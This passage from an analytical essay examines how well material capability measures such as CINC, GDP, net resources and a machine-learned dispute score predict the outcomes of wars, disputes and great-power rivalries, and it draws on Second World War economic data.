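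The data that Lindley and Schildkraut compiled on 79 interstate wars from 1815 to 1991 allow a more direct comparison. They compared the two sides' CINC scores on the first day of each war, and they sorted the wars by whether other states joined in afterwards. They report how often the side that started the war won, rather than how often the stronger side did, but the second can be worked out from their breakdown:

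| | Decided wars | Won by the side with the higher CINC score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state joined later | 56 | 35 | 63% |
| At least one state joined later | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| All wars | 72 | 40 | 56% |

These figures use the Correlates of War project's coding of who won and leave out seven draws. The project's separate data set on militarized disputes counts fewer wars as decided, but it also gives 56% (35 of 63).

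When coalition wars and wars with late joiners are included, CINC did about as badly as Biddle's phrase suggests. A success rate of 56% in 72 wars is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 44% to 66%, so CINC may have predicted no better than a coin toss. In the wars that no third party joined, the rate was 63%. That is closer to Beckley's 70%, and samples this small could easily differ by seven points by chance. Whether third parties stayed out may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two scholars.

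Strong attackers' win rate fell the most when other states joined the war. In wars without joiners, states or coalitions that attacked with at least three times their target's capabilities won 72% of the time, averaged across the two codings. When other states joined, such attackers won two of eight wars. They won none of the five in which another state came to the target's aid.

Defenders of material indices can reasonably reply that CINC scores from the first day of a war leave out the factories and soldiers of states that join later. If these were included, the side with more resources might turn out to have won after all. That would support the claim that resources win wars, but a government still couldn't tell whether it will win by comparing two scores, because it would also have to predict who will join. Governments may have been bad at this. Lindley and Schildkraut cite older research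 that found allies came to their partners' aid only about 25% of the time, and newer work by Brett Ashley Leeds that puts the reliability of alliances at 74.5%. An attacker who relied on the older figure would have greatly underestimated the chance that its target's allies would join the war.

CINC also seems to have become less informative. Attackers with at least a threefold advantage won around 80% of their wars up to 1900, but only 45% since then and 42% since 1945, counting draws as failures. Over the whole period, winning attackers had on average 2.71 times their target's capabilities, and losing attackers had 1.14 times. After 1945 the two averages were closer, at 1.95 and 1.48. Each post-1945 average is based on only seven wars, and Lindley and Schildkraut call the decline in CINC's predictive power modest. Still, Biddle chose the century in which the index performed worst.

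Lindley and Schildkraut got results similar to those from CINC when they used a measure built only from troops and military spending. They could apply this measure to only 47 of the 79 wars, because in the other 32 data on troops or spending were missing for at least one side.

### Betting on whoever starts the war

One rule uses no material data and predicts that the side that started the war will win. The win rates given earlier for these attackers, over 70% before 1900 and about a third since 1945, count draws as failures to win. Comparing them with the success rates of indices requires excluding the draws.

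| Period | Decided wars | Won by the side that started the war | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 25 | 78% |
| 1901–1991 | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| 1946–1991 only | 17 | 8 | 47% |
| Whole period | 72 | 48 | 67% |

By this count, the rule that the attacker wins worked well in the nineteenth century but was useless after 1945. The opposite rule would have done little better, since defenders won 9 of the 17 wars after 1945 that had a winner. The biggest change was the rise in draws, from none of the wars up to 1900 to 6 of the 23 after 1945.

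Over the whole period, predicting that the attacker would win was right in 48 of the 72 decided wars, and predicting that the side with the higher CINC score would win was right in 40. The attacker rule reflects some material information, since attackers had the higher score in 49 of all 79 wars. But attackers with the higher score won 31 of their 46 decided wars (67%) and attackers with the lower score won 17 of 26 (65%), so knowing which side ranked higher added almost nothing to knowing who had attacked.

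This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it looks, because weaker states that choose to attack presumably tend to be the ones with a good plan or a distracted opponent, which is a selection effect. The ranking was also more useful in wars that no other state joined. In those wars, attackers with the higher score won 28 of 36 (78%) and those with the lower score won 13 of 20 (65%). A large material advantage predicted victory quite well, as attackers with at least a threefold advantage won 23 of 27 (85%).

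Net resources appear to add more than CINC does. In the 141 pairings from thirdwave, the side with more net resources won 76% of the time, and the attacker won 70% of the time (99 pairings). Attackers with more net resources than their target won 82 of 99 pairings (83%), while those with less won 17 of 42 (40%). That gap is far bigger than the one CINC produced in the 79 wars, and it is probably the best argument in these counts for preferring net resources. It still doesn't prove that net resources predict winners better than betting on the attacker does. The two methods disagree only about those 42 pairings, in which net resources were right 25 times and betting on the attacker was right 17 times. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in four.

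The rule has its own problem, because people disagree about who started many wars. The Correlates of War project defines the initiator as the side that made the first attack in strength. In its data on disputes, the initiator is the state that took the first militarized action, which makes Poland the initiator of the Second World War. The two definitions give different answers for 22 of the 79 wars. Lindley and Schildkraut mostly define the initiator as the state that wanted to overturn the status quo. Attackers won between 36% and 53% of wars after 1900, depending on how one defines the attacker and codes outcomes, but every version shows a fall in their win rate from the nineteenth century.

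Other counts of initiators' success show less of a decline, or none. Among the studies that Lindley and Schildkraut review, Bueno de Mesquita found that initiators won 42 of 58 interstate wars between 1815 and 1974, or 72%. Wang and Ray counted only wars involving great powers, starting in 1495. Initiators won just over half of these in each of the first three centuries, then 74% in the nineteenth century and 67% in the twentieth. Perhaps great powers have kept choosing their wars fairly well while smaller states have not, though differences in coding could also explain much of the gap between the counts.

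Some outcomes are hard to score under any definition. Many historians argue that Anwar Sadat of Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting to win militarily, hoping that a war would create enough international pressure to recover the territory Egypt had lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that he would have preferred to win it back by force, which is surely true. But if a state can lose the fighting and still get what it wanted, an index that wrongly predicts who wins a war may correctly predict who wins the rivalry.

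### Wealth, democracy and the fear of coups

Success rates test one measure at a time, so researchers use regressions to weigh several factors together. A regression estimates how the chance of winning changes with one factor when the others stay the same. Much of this work began with David Lake's 1992 observation that democracies win a larger share of their wars than other states do.

Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* describes two kinds of explanation for why democracies tend to win their wars, both of which Dan Reiter and Allan Stam did much to develop. The first is that democracies choose their wars better, because open debate exposes bad plans and leaders who expect voters to punish a defeat avoid wars they might lose. The second is that democracies fight better, because their soldiers show more initiative and believe more in the cause, and their enemies surrender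 more readily in the expectation of decent treatment. Some scholars add that democracy promotes economic growth, which lets democracies outproduce their opponents.

If democracies win only because they choose easier wars, their record is a poor guide to how one would do against an enemy it had not chosen. If they win by outproducing their enemies, a good capability index already includes that advantage. An index leaves out something it should count only if democracies' soldiers fight better with the same equipment.

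Biddle and Long tested democracy's apparent advantage on battles, because there have been many more battles than wars. Education and skills, relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and culture accounted for most of that advantage, and once they were in the regression, the effect of democracy itself became negative. *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (Beckley 2010) then added economic development. In hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. With development in the regression, culture and education no longer had a significant effect, and democracy's effect was again negative.

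An advantage can turn into a disadvantage in this way without any error in the data. Here is an invented example with 140 wars:

| | Rich states | Poor states | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | won 45 of 60 (75%) | won 4 of 10 (40%) | won 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Other regimes | won 8 of 10 (80%) | won 27 of 60 (45%) | won 35 of 70 (50%) |

Democracies win wars twenty percentage points more often than other regimes overall, because more of them are rich. Among rich states they win five points less often than other regimes, and the gap is the same among poor states. Being a democracy therefore predicts victory only when a state's income is unknown.

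Democracy could still have helped those states win by making them rich in the first place, and holding wealth constant would hide that effect. Biddle and Long make this point about their own factors, leaving open whether democracy produces good education and harmonious relations with the army or merely tends to occur alongside them.

The distinction matters less for prediction, because income per head can be a good predictor even if it works partly as a sign of schooling, training and competent organisation. This would explain why multiplying GDP by GDP per head improves on GDP alone, and it considerably narrows the dispute between Beckley and Biddle. In his 2010 article, Beckley accepts that indices which ignore how well armies fight are unsound. Unlike Biddle, he traces the difference in skill mainly to economic development, which one can look up before a war. If he is right, the coin-flip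 result counts against measures of gross resources, but much less against measures that take development into account.

But development does not seem to fully explain who wins. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, studied wars rather than battles, using a new data set on how governments treat their armies. Many rulers fear their own officers more than any foreign enemy. They "coup-proof" the army by purging capable commanders and promoting loyal ones, or they use it mainly to control the population. States whose rulers do either appear substantially less likely to win interstate wars, even when the regression controls for regime type and material capabilities.

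Earlier studies had often measured a government's relations with its army by whether the country had recently had a coup. Narang and Talmadge point out that the United States and Iraq looked the same by that measure in 1991. Neither had had a recent coup, the United States because its officers accept civilian rule and Iraq because Saddam Hussein had removed anyone who might have attempted one. A material capability index also misses this difference, because it includes soldiers and budgets but not how generals are chosen. Outsiders can also observe coup-proofing before a war, which makes it more useful for forecasting than morale or resolve. However, rulers may purge their armies because the state is already in trouble, in which case the purges are partly a symptom of weakness.

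Strategy is harder to include in a regression. Stam classified each side's approach as manoeuvre, attrition or punishment, but Biddle and Long consider these codings subjective. Whoever assigns them generally knows how the war ended, and may be inclined to label a victorious campaign as manoeuvre and a failed one as attrition. Other researchers have used military spending per soldier as a measure of quality. This is more objective, but it also depends on whether a country has conscripts, who are cheap, or a large navy, which is expensive. The United States also spends heavily on getting its forces overseas and keeping them comfortable there. High spending per soldier may therefore not reflect better weapons or training.

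Regressions on wars also have few cases. Of the 79 wars, 72 had a clear winner, and the factors that researchers want to separate tend to occur together. Democracies are more often Western and well educated, and their armies more often stay out of politics. Estimating the separate effect of any one of these traits depends on the states that combine them in unusual ways. Biddle and Long give the examples of India, Brazil and interwar France among the democracies, and North Korea, China and Nazi Germany among the autocracies. The estimated effect of democracy can therefore depend heavily on how a few such countries fared.

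## Disputes short of war and predictions tested on unseen cases

There are too few wars to separate the factors that decide them, so researchers also study the far more numerous militarized disputes in the Correlates of War data. These can include mobilisations at a border as well as invasions. Most end without either side winning or backing down.

Full-scale war is uncommon even among international crises. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* gives figures from the ICB data, a separate and more selective collection that leaves out routine border incidents and provocations that fizzled out. Since 1945, about a quarter of these crises involved no violence, a third minor clashes, another quarter serious clashes, and 17% full-scale war. Success rates at predicting who wins wars therefore cover a small and unusually violent share of international disputes.

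Resources might matter either more or less in a minor dispute than in a war. If a great power sends only two patrol boats to a quarrel over fishing rights, its steel production doesn't add to the force it has committed. But its opponent knows that more ships could follow, and may back down for that reason.

### Disputes that somebody won

Beckley tested his measures on 276 disputes that had a winner. The side with the higher GDP won 64% of them, as did the side with the higher CINC score, while the side with more net resources won 70%. These figures are more precise than those for his 54 wars because the sample is five times as large. A success rate of 64% in 276 disputes is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 70%, which is clearly better than a coin toss.

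The larger sample also gives somewhat better evidence that net resources are the better measure. With a lead of six points, net resources correctly predicted about 16 more disputes than CINC. A lead that large would arise by chance about one time in 60 if the two measures disagreed on 40 disputes, but more than one time in eight if they disagreed on 100. Some pairs of states also have repeated disputes, which are not independent of one another.

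In Beckley's data, the stronger side did slightly worse in disputes than in wars on every measure. The side ranked stronger by CINC, for example, won 70% of wars but 64% of disputes. The selection effect should produce the opposite pattern. If weak states tend to concede when they have no hidden advantage, a count of wars leaves out many of the stronger side's easiest successes. Dispute data should recover some of them, because a state that backs down after an open threat is recorded as the loser.

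There are too few wars for this difference to mean much, and states that concede before anyone threatens them are still missing from the data. The stronger side may also care less about a minor dispute than about a war. But counting concessions made in disputes short of war did not raise the success rate, as it might have if selection were hiding a much stronger effect of resources.

### Forecasts that allow for a stalemate

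Carroll and Kenkel found that the CINC capability ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes turn out. Both this result and the 64% success rate Beckley found in 276 disputes can be correct, because Beckley left out the disputes that nobody won.

Suppose 750 of 1,000 disputes end in stalemate and 250 have a winner. The side with the higher index score wins 160 of those 250, or 64%. A forecaster who knows only how often each outcome occurs would give every dispute a 75% chance of stalemate and each side a 12.5% chance of winning. A forecaster who also knows the index scores can give the higher-ranked side a 16% chance and the lower-ranked side 9%. The table compares the two forecasters' average penalties under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, and adds two better indices.

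| Forecaster's information | Stalemate | Higher-ranked side wins | Lower-ranked side wins | Average penalty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No index | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.736 | none |
| Index right in 64% of decided disputes | 75% | 16% | 9% | 0.726 | 1.4% |
| Index right in 70% of decided disputes | 75% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 0.715 | 2.8% |
| Index right in all decided disputes | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.562 | 24% |

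An index with a 64% success rate reduces the penalty by only 1.4%. It doesn't improve the forecasts for the 750 stalemates, and it changes the probabilities only slightly in the other 250 disputes. Even an index that always identified the winner would reduce the penalty by only 24%, because the forecaster still wouldn't know whether a dispute would have a winner. If forecasters had to name only the likeliest outcome, all four would say "stalemate" every time and be right in 75% of disputes, so the index would seem useless.

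The example assumes that the index does not help predict which disputes will end in stalemate. A real capability ratio might help, for instance if lopsided disputes are more likely to have a winner. The two studies also used different sets of disputes, which could explain part of the difference between their conclusions. But the treatment of stalemates is enough to explain how CINC can look moderately useful in one study and nearly worthless in the other.

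The 64% is the relevant figure for predicting which side will win, given that one of them does. A government considering a threat needs to know how likely it is to get what it wants, and a stalemate usually counts as a failure. In the invented example, the stronger side gets its way in only 16% of disputes, which is nearly twice as often as the weaker side but gives little reason for confidence.

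### Resolve

In 1983, the political scientist Zeev Maoz examined a random sample of 164 disputes and found that the outcome was related to resolve but not to capabilities. This is consistent with the idea that the side that cares more usually prevails in confrontations short of war, where neither side uses most of its strength.

The finding about capabilities is weaker than it sounds, because the sample of 164 disputes may include few that had a winner. If a quarter of them did, as in the invented example, 41 cases were decided. An index with a true success rate of 64% would be right in about 26 of those, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten. Maoz could therefore have found no relationship even if Beckley's figure is exactly right.

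The finding about resolve depends on how researchers measure resolve. One measure is what each side did during the dispute, such as whether it answered a threat by mobilising. But a government that has already decided to give in will not mobilise, so this measure partly records the outcome it is supposed to explain. A state may also escalate because it is strong and expects to win, so some of the effect of capabilities would be counted as an effect of resolve.

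Measuring resolve before the dispute avoids the first problem. For instance, a researcher could record whether the disputed land borders one of the states or is home to that state's citizens. If such indicators predicted outcomes better than capabilities did, a forecaster would have good reason to give resolve more weight than capabilities. A correlation between behaviour during the dispute and its outcome mostly helps to explain the outcome afterwards.

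### A score built by machine learning

The weakness of the capability ratio could mean that material resources have little to do with how disputes end, or that CINC combines them badly. Carroll and Kenkel tested this by building a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. They report that it predicts dispute outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio does.

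CINC averages a state's six world shares into a single number before any comparison with a rival. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that the DOE score instead uses each component as a separate predictor. Past disputes determine how much each component counts. The score is a probability that one state would win if it fought the other, whereas the capability ratio has to be converted into a probability.

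In their article *Replication Data for*, Kenkel and Carroll first dealt with gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which fills in each missing figure several times with different plausible values. This produces several complete versions of the data, and the differences between them reflect how uncertain the missing figures are. The researchers then trained an ensemble, a combination of different machine-learning models, on these versions and used it to make the predictions.

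The separate components may predict so much better than their average because states with the same average can have very different strengths. Suppose one state has 12% of the world's people, city dwellers and troops, but 2% of its steel, energy use and military spending, and another has these shares the other way round. Both have a CINC score of 0.07, so they have the same capability ratio against any given opponent. Yet the first has a huge, poorly equipped army, while the second has a small army backed by far more industry and money. If states of the second kind have done better in past disputes, a model fitted to the separate components can use that pattern, which is lost when only the average is available.

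Beckley's formula also distinguishes between these two states, because the industrial one would almost certainly have a much higher income per head. He chose his formula on theoretical grounds, while Carroll and Kenkel derived theirs from data. Their models may partly reflect the same point, since a state's energy use and steel output relative to its population roughly indicate how developed it is. If so, the success of the DOE score would support his criticism of using gross resources to measure power.

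The capability ratio also hides absolute size. Two states with CINC scores of 0.15 and 0.05 have the same ratio as two with scores of 0.0003 and 0.0001. The stronger state in the first pair may be able to invade the weaker one, while perhaps neither state in the second can do much more than fire across the border. Hirshleifer's difference form assumes that the size of the gap matters, whereas a model with separate components can be fitted to past disputes to test whether it does.

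Equal weighting evidently discards a good deal of information, but this does not show that the information is about who is stronger. Suppose that a model can sort the 1,000 invented disputes into two equal groups, with stalemate rates of 95% and 55%. The model is no better than the simple index at predicting who wins the disputes that do not end in stalemate, so the higher-ranked side still wins 64% of those in each group. The penalty falls by 17.5%, about thirteen times the improvement from the index alone. A tenfold gain could thus come almost entirely from recognising which disputes will end in stalemate.

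"An order of magnitude better" is also relative to a very low standard. In the invented example, ten times the index's improvement would be about 14%, which would still leave most of the forecaster's uncertainty. The gain is good evidence against the standard way of combining the six components, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the outcome of a dispute with confidence from population, industry and military budgets.

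### Prediction without explanation

Beckley objects that the DOE score is built from dispute outcomes and so cannot explain them. Similarly, a football rating computed from past results may predict the next match well, but it would be circular to say that a team won those past matches because of its high rating. A theory of power should identify what makes one side stronger, and an ensemble of models provides no simple explanation.

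This objection holds if the goal is explanation, but Carroll and Kenkel wanted a better proxy for relative power that other researchers could use when studying something else. The score therefore has to capture what states could expect from a fight, but it doesn't have to show why. The objection also has less force against tests on unseen cases, because a model can't predict disputes that played no part in building it merely by repeating results it was given.

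A better proxy could be useful to many other researchers, since *The Balance of Power and War* reports about 1,200 Google Scholar results for "CINC score" between 2000 and 2025. Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 analyses that had included power as a control, a factor that researchers hold constant while they study another. They list sources on subjects as varied as river treaties, refugees, trade and the laws of war. Replacing the capability ratio with the DOE score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to build the models and on data not used to build them. The test on unseen data makes this stronger evidence than Beckley's 24 reruns, which had no such test.

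The change of measure also reversed a substantive conclusion of a 2008 study by William Reed and three co-authors, which examined how the chance of conflict depends on the match between a state's power and its share of the benefits of peace. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with DOE scores, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power, as bargaining theory predicts. The original study may have missed this pattern because its measure of power was poor.

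*The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less important, arguing that the usual measures correlate so strongly that switching between them is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study. This is compatible with the reruns, since a different measure can improve a model's fit without changing its main conclusion. But when predicting a particular conflict, even a small difference between two measures matters if they favour opposite sides.

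The DOE score has drawbacks that CINC does not. Anyone with the six world shares can compute CINC on paper, while Kenkel and Carroll warn that their own code may give slightly different results on different computers, though not enough to affect the conclusions. More seriously, the models were trained on states that got into disputes, but studies of why conflicts start also need scores for pairs that never did. Those pairs may have stayed at peace because both sides could see how a fight would end. Scoring them therefore means extrapolating from disputes to relationships that may differ in ways the components do not capture.

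### Predicting who will join

Most conflict forecasting tries to predict whether violence will break out, and much less of it concerns how a conflict will end. *Fighting in the Shadow of Intervention*, a project by rjcarroll (Carroll's account on the code-sharing site GitHub), addresses whether outsiders will intervene, which matters a great deal for who wins. It applies machine learning to 190 civil wars that began between 1946 and 2014 to estimate which states would help the government or the rebels. The DOE score is one of about 105 inputs, which also include alliances, rivalries and ethnic ties.

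The method trains nine models of three kinds: decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks. It tests them by cross-validation, predicting each tenth of the data from the rest. It then weights each model by how much it contributes to the combined forecast on the held-out parts. One neural network received about 45% of the weight and a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees, about 39%. A third model received 11%, and the other six, including all four logistic regressions, shared about 6%. Logistic regression is a standard tool in conflict research, and in its basic form it adds up the effects of separate factors. Its small weight suggests that who intervenes depends on combinations of factors that this basic form misses.

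On held-out cases, the combined forecast had a 47.3% lower penalty than the baseline. This is a large improvement, but the forecasts were of intervention in civil wars, so it doesn't measure how well anyone can predict the winner of a dispute between states. This kind of cross-validation also usually uses data from later wars to predict earlier ones, and governments don't have data from future wars when they make forecasts.

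The project then uses its estimates to test whether expected intervention affects the outbreak of civil war. Expected help for the government appeared to deter rebellion, with a coefficient of −1.62, but the 95% interval ran from −4.63 to +0.69, so the true effect could be zero or the reverse. Errors in the machine-learned estimates accounted for 92% of this uncertainty. Treating those estimates as known facts would have made the standard error 3.5 times smaller and the deterrent effect look well established.

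## Rivalries over decades and the two world wars

A material advantage may count for more over decades than in any single war or dispute. A state that loses one war can rebuild and try again, and small advantages add up over many contests. Total war, in which governments put half or more of national output into fighting, might have the same effect in a few years, because it leaves little of either side's economy unused.

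### Four long rivalries

Beckley examined four rivalries between great powers: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia, and the United States and the Soviet Union. In each pair, at least one gross measure favoured the larger, poorer state, but that state fared worse.

The table applies his formula, GDP multiplied by GDP per head, to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The 1938 figures come from *The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998), which took them mainly from Maddison's work. Each percentage is the first-named state's share of the pair's total.

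| Rivalry | Year | Share of GDP | Share of net resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against China | 1820 | 14% | 31% |
| | 1870 | 35% | 76% |
| Japan against China | 1890 | 16% | 27% |
| | 1938 | 35% | 62% |
| Germany against Russia | 1913 | about 50% | about 70% |
| United States against Soviet Union | 1938 | 69% | 86% |
| | 1973 | 70% | 86% |

China had the bigger economy in both of its rivalries, but most of its output went to feeding several hundred million people. It also had heavy security costs. The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 killed perhaps 20 million people, and Britain and France attacked China while its government was still fighting the rebels. In 1913 Russia produced about as much as Germany but had more than twice the population, so it had far less to spare per person. It also had a much longer frontier to guard.

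The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a state that looked stronger than it was. In 1977 Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, published an index in which it scored twice as high as the United States. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Cline added up scores for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the sum by a score for national strategy and will. If two states have equal material scores and an analyst rates one at 1.2 for strategy and will and the other at 0.6, the first comes out twice as powerful. Any index that includes resolve has the same problem, because someone has to guess the number.

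CINC also overstated the strength of the Soviet Union, which had more people, more soldiers and more steel than the United States. Soviet factories used a lot of energy and material for what they produced. About a fifth of the workforce was in farming in the 1970s, yet the country still had to import grain. It also kept garrisons in Eastern Europe and a large army on the Chinese border. By Harrison's figures, Soviet income per head was 35% of the American level in 1938, 36% in 1973 and 33% in 1987, so half a century of industrialisation had not narrowed the gap.

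This case is good evidence against CINC and Cline's index, but it does little to show that net resources are better than GDP. The United States had about 70% of the pair's GDP in 1973, so anyone who compared the two economies would have picked the right side. Soviet output was harder to estimate at the time. The CIA put it at more than half the American level, while Maddison's later estimate for 1973 is about 43%. Beckley's formula magnifies such errors because it squares GDP, so overestimating a country's output by 20% makes its net resources 44% too high.

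### How much four cases can prove

Beckley chose four rivalries in which gross and net measures diverged. This is a sensible way to compare the measures, but it does not show how often the side with more net resources prevails in rivalries generally. China and Russia were also the only losers, each appearing twice (Russia once as the Soviet Union). If Chinese and Russian governments were weak for reasons other than poverty, all four cases would still seem to support the theory.

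Beckley chose the proxy and interpreted each case himself, and small choices matter. Britain beat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and Japan beat China in 1894–95. By Maddison's estimates, China had more net resources than Britain in 1820 and more than Japan in 1890. Britain may have roughly caught up by 1839, but Japan could hardly have done so in four years. Both victories are less surprising on net resources than on GDP, but these figures still favour China in the second war. Estimates of nineteenth-century Chinese output are rough, so the second war is weak evidence against the formula, but it is also hard to count as a clear success.

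It's also hard to say who won a rivalry. Germany defeated Russia in the First World War and imposed a harsh peace on it in March 1918, then lost the war to Russia's former allies in November. Japan occupied much of China from 1937 but surrendered in 1945, mainly because of its war with the United States. The side with more net resources can therefore change from winner to loser if a historian chooses a later end date.

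People can draw quite different conclusions about the future from the same measure. Beckley's book *Unrivaled* argues that the United States will remain the only superpower. According to a review in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, this argument rests on his view that GDP exaggerates China's strength. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* applies net resources to past rivalries and agrees that the United States will stay ahead, but finds that China will be a far more powerful competitor than any the United States faced in the twentieth century. A success rate treats a lead of 51 to 49 the same as one of 86 to 14, even though the difference matters enormously to a government that has to live with the rival for decades.

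### Shares that seldom change

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, examined whether evenly matched states are more likely to fight. He found that states' capabilities are largely static. States entered the international system in geographic clusters, and neighbours then developed in similar ways, so the differences between them hardly changed either. Once he accounted for the conditions under which states entered the system, the statistical link between parity and the outbreak of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. He found no link between parity and war over the same period.

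Some of this stability could come from the data. *Appendix A* to Gibler's article reports that military spending is missing for about 14% of the yearly entries in the CINC data, far more than for any other component. Leaders often have reasons to hide what they spend, and records can get lost in wartime. Filling a gap with a value between those of the years on either side smooths away any sudden change in spending, and such changes are most likely around wars.

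Rivalry can also keep two states close to parity, because each arms and raises taxes in response to the other. A capability ratio near one may then be a result of the rivalry and be of little use in predicting how it will end.

If shares seldom change, a forecaster can expect today's ranking to hold for a long time, but cannot use a nearly constant share to predict when a rivalry will turn. The American share of the two superpowers' net resources was 86% in both 1938 and 1973. Somebody who relied on it in 1950 would have picked the right side but could not have predicted when the Soviet Union would collapse. To explain why it collapsed in 1991, historians have to consider factors that did change, such as Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the nationalist movements in the Soviet republics.

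Germany and Russia are an even harder pair to predict. Germany had about 70% of their combined net resources in both 1913 and 1938, but Russia collapsed in 1917, whereas the Red Army took Berlin in 1945. If the first outcome counts as a successful prediction, the second has to count as a failure. Germany also fought Britain, France and eventually the United States in both wars, so its other enemies do not easily explain the difference.

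Because countries' shares of material capability seldom change much, decades of data also contain less information than they seem to. Forty-five yearly observations of the Cold War are close to one observation repeated 45 times. China's rise since about 1980 is an exception, and governments worry most about exceptions of this kind.

### The balance in the two world wars

The world wars are the best evidence that material strength predicts victory. In both, the coalition with the larger economy won. Broadberry and Harrison (2008) conclude in *Economics of the World Wars* that resources won both wars, "given time".

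In November 1914 the Allies, counting their colonies, had 5.2 times the population of the Central Powers and 2.9 times their GDP. By November 1918, after Russia had left the war and the United States had joined, the ratios were 8.2 and 4.6. These figures include hundreds of millions of poor people who contributed little. Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing dominions such as Canada, had about eight times Britain's population but produced roughly the same output as Britain, and their own people needed most of it to live. Among the great powers alone, the Allied advantage in GDP was 1.8 to 1 in 1914 and 2.5 to 1 in 1918.

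Harrison estimated the annual GDP of the great powers during the Second World War. The Allied-to-Axis ratio in this table compares Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and France (until its defeat) with Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. French output counts on the Axis side during the occupation, and Italian output counts on the Allied side from 1944.

| Year | Allied GDP ÷ Axis GDP | Soviet GDP ÷ German GDP |
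|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The Allied-to-Axis ratio makes Allied victory look much more certain than it was, because it includes the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, though neither was fighting the Axis until 1941. In 1940, after the fall of France, Britain's output was $316 billion (in 1990 prices), compared with $561 billion for Germany, Austria and Italy.

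The ratio also depends on which territories are counted. In 1942 it was 2.1 to 1 for the great powers alone, but Axis conquests had brought the two sides close to parity when all the land each side controlled is included. Harrison valued this land at its 1938 output and found an Allied advantage of 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China, a doubtful military asset. The Allied advantage in population was 2.7 to 1 in 1938, before the count included the United States, the Soviet Union and China. By 1942 it was 1.9 to 1 with China and 1.2 to 1 without.

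But the conquered territories were worth much less to Germany than their pre-war output. Germany extracted 30–40% of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and far less from the farming regions of Eastern Europe. France supplied it with as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union, although Germany had invaded the east partly to feed itself. Occupied France's output also fell every year after 1941, while American output in 1944 was nearly twice its 1938 level.

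### Why wealth helped in total war

Broadberry and Harrison argue that a country's size helped it more in war if the country was also rich. In both wars, richer countries tended to expand production, raise government spending and mobilize men out of proportion to their GDP. Poor economies tended to collapse.

The main reason in the First World War was food. Russia struggled to feed its cities, while Britain did not starve. Many observers had expected the opposite, because Russian peasants could feed themselves and Britain imported so much of its food. The Russian government took young men and horses from the farms, and factories that had made goods for the countryside turned to weapons. Peasants then had little reason to sell grain, because there was nothing to buy with the money, so they ate it or kept it. The army took most of what did reach the market, and the cities went hungry. The Russian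 government made this worse by holding down the price it paid farmers, whereas Britain paid its farmers more and they grew more.

GDP per head might deserve a place in an index of power because it roughly indicates how much a government can take from an economy before the economy breaks down. It may also explain the order of collapse in the First World War, which Harrison describes as poorest first: Russia, then Austria-Hungary, then Germany.

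The Soviet Union in the Second World War doesn't fit this pattern. It was poorer than Italy, yet it moved 44% of its national product from civilian to military uses between 1940 and 1942, more than any other great power managed in two years. Broadberry and Harrison credit the collectivisation of farming, which had been enormously destructive in peacetime but gave the state control of the food supply. Even so, in the lecture notes *World War II*, Harrison (2019) describes the Soviet economy as excessively mobilised and close to collapse in the first phase of the war.

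### From output to war effort

GDP measures the resources states could have used, but how much each side committed depended on how far it mobilised. The percentages below, from Harrison, are military outlays as a share of national income. The Soviet figures are in constant prices and the others in current prices.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% |
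| Britain | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| Soviet Union | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% |
| Germany | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% |
| Italy | 12% | 23% | 22% | 21% |
| Japan | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% |

Multiplying these shares by each country's GDP gives a rough estimate of the resources committed to the war. The Allies committed 1.3 times as much as the Axis in 1941, 1.9 times in 1942 and 2.3 times in 1943. Adding 35% of French output to the German side lowers these ratios to about 1.1, 1.7 and 2.1. In 1941 a twofold advantage in GDP gave the Allies only a small advantage in war effort, because the largest economy had barely begun to mobilise. This fits the timing of the war well, since the Axis was winning almost everywhere until the middle of 1942. In his lecture notes, Harrison places the turning point in the second half of that year, with the battles of Midway, Alamein and Stalingrad, although Midway was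 fought in early June.

Economic size mattered least on the Eastern Front, the largest of the Second World War. By a rough calculation, Soviet GDP in 1942 was about 70% of Germany's, and the Soviet war effort was about 60% of Germany's. Yet Soviet factories made 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year against Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft against 11,600. Even perfect GDP figures would have led an analyst to expect Germany to have more tanks. Allied aid helped the Soviet Union, but it was also much better at turning resources into weapons. It made long runs of a few standard designs, while German industry still relied on skilled craftsmen and kept altering its products.

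In the other theatres the Allied margin was so large that mobilisation hardly mattered. Harrison remarks that it made no difference whether Italy mobilised 20% of its income or Japan 70%, because both economies were tiny next to the combined American and British ones.

### Could the richer side have lost?

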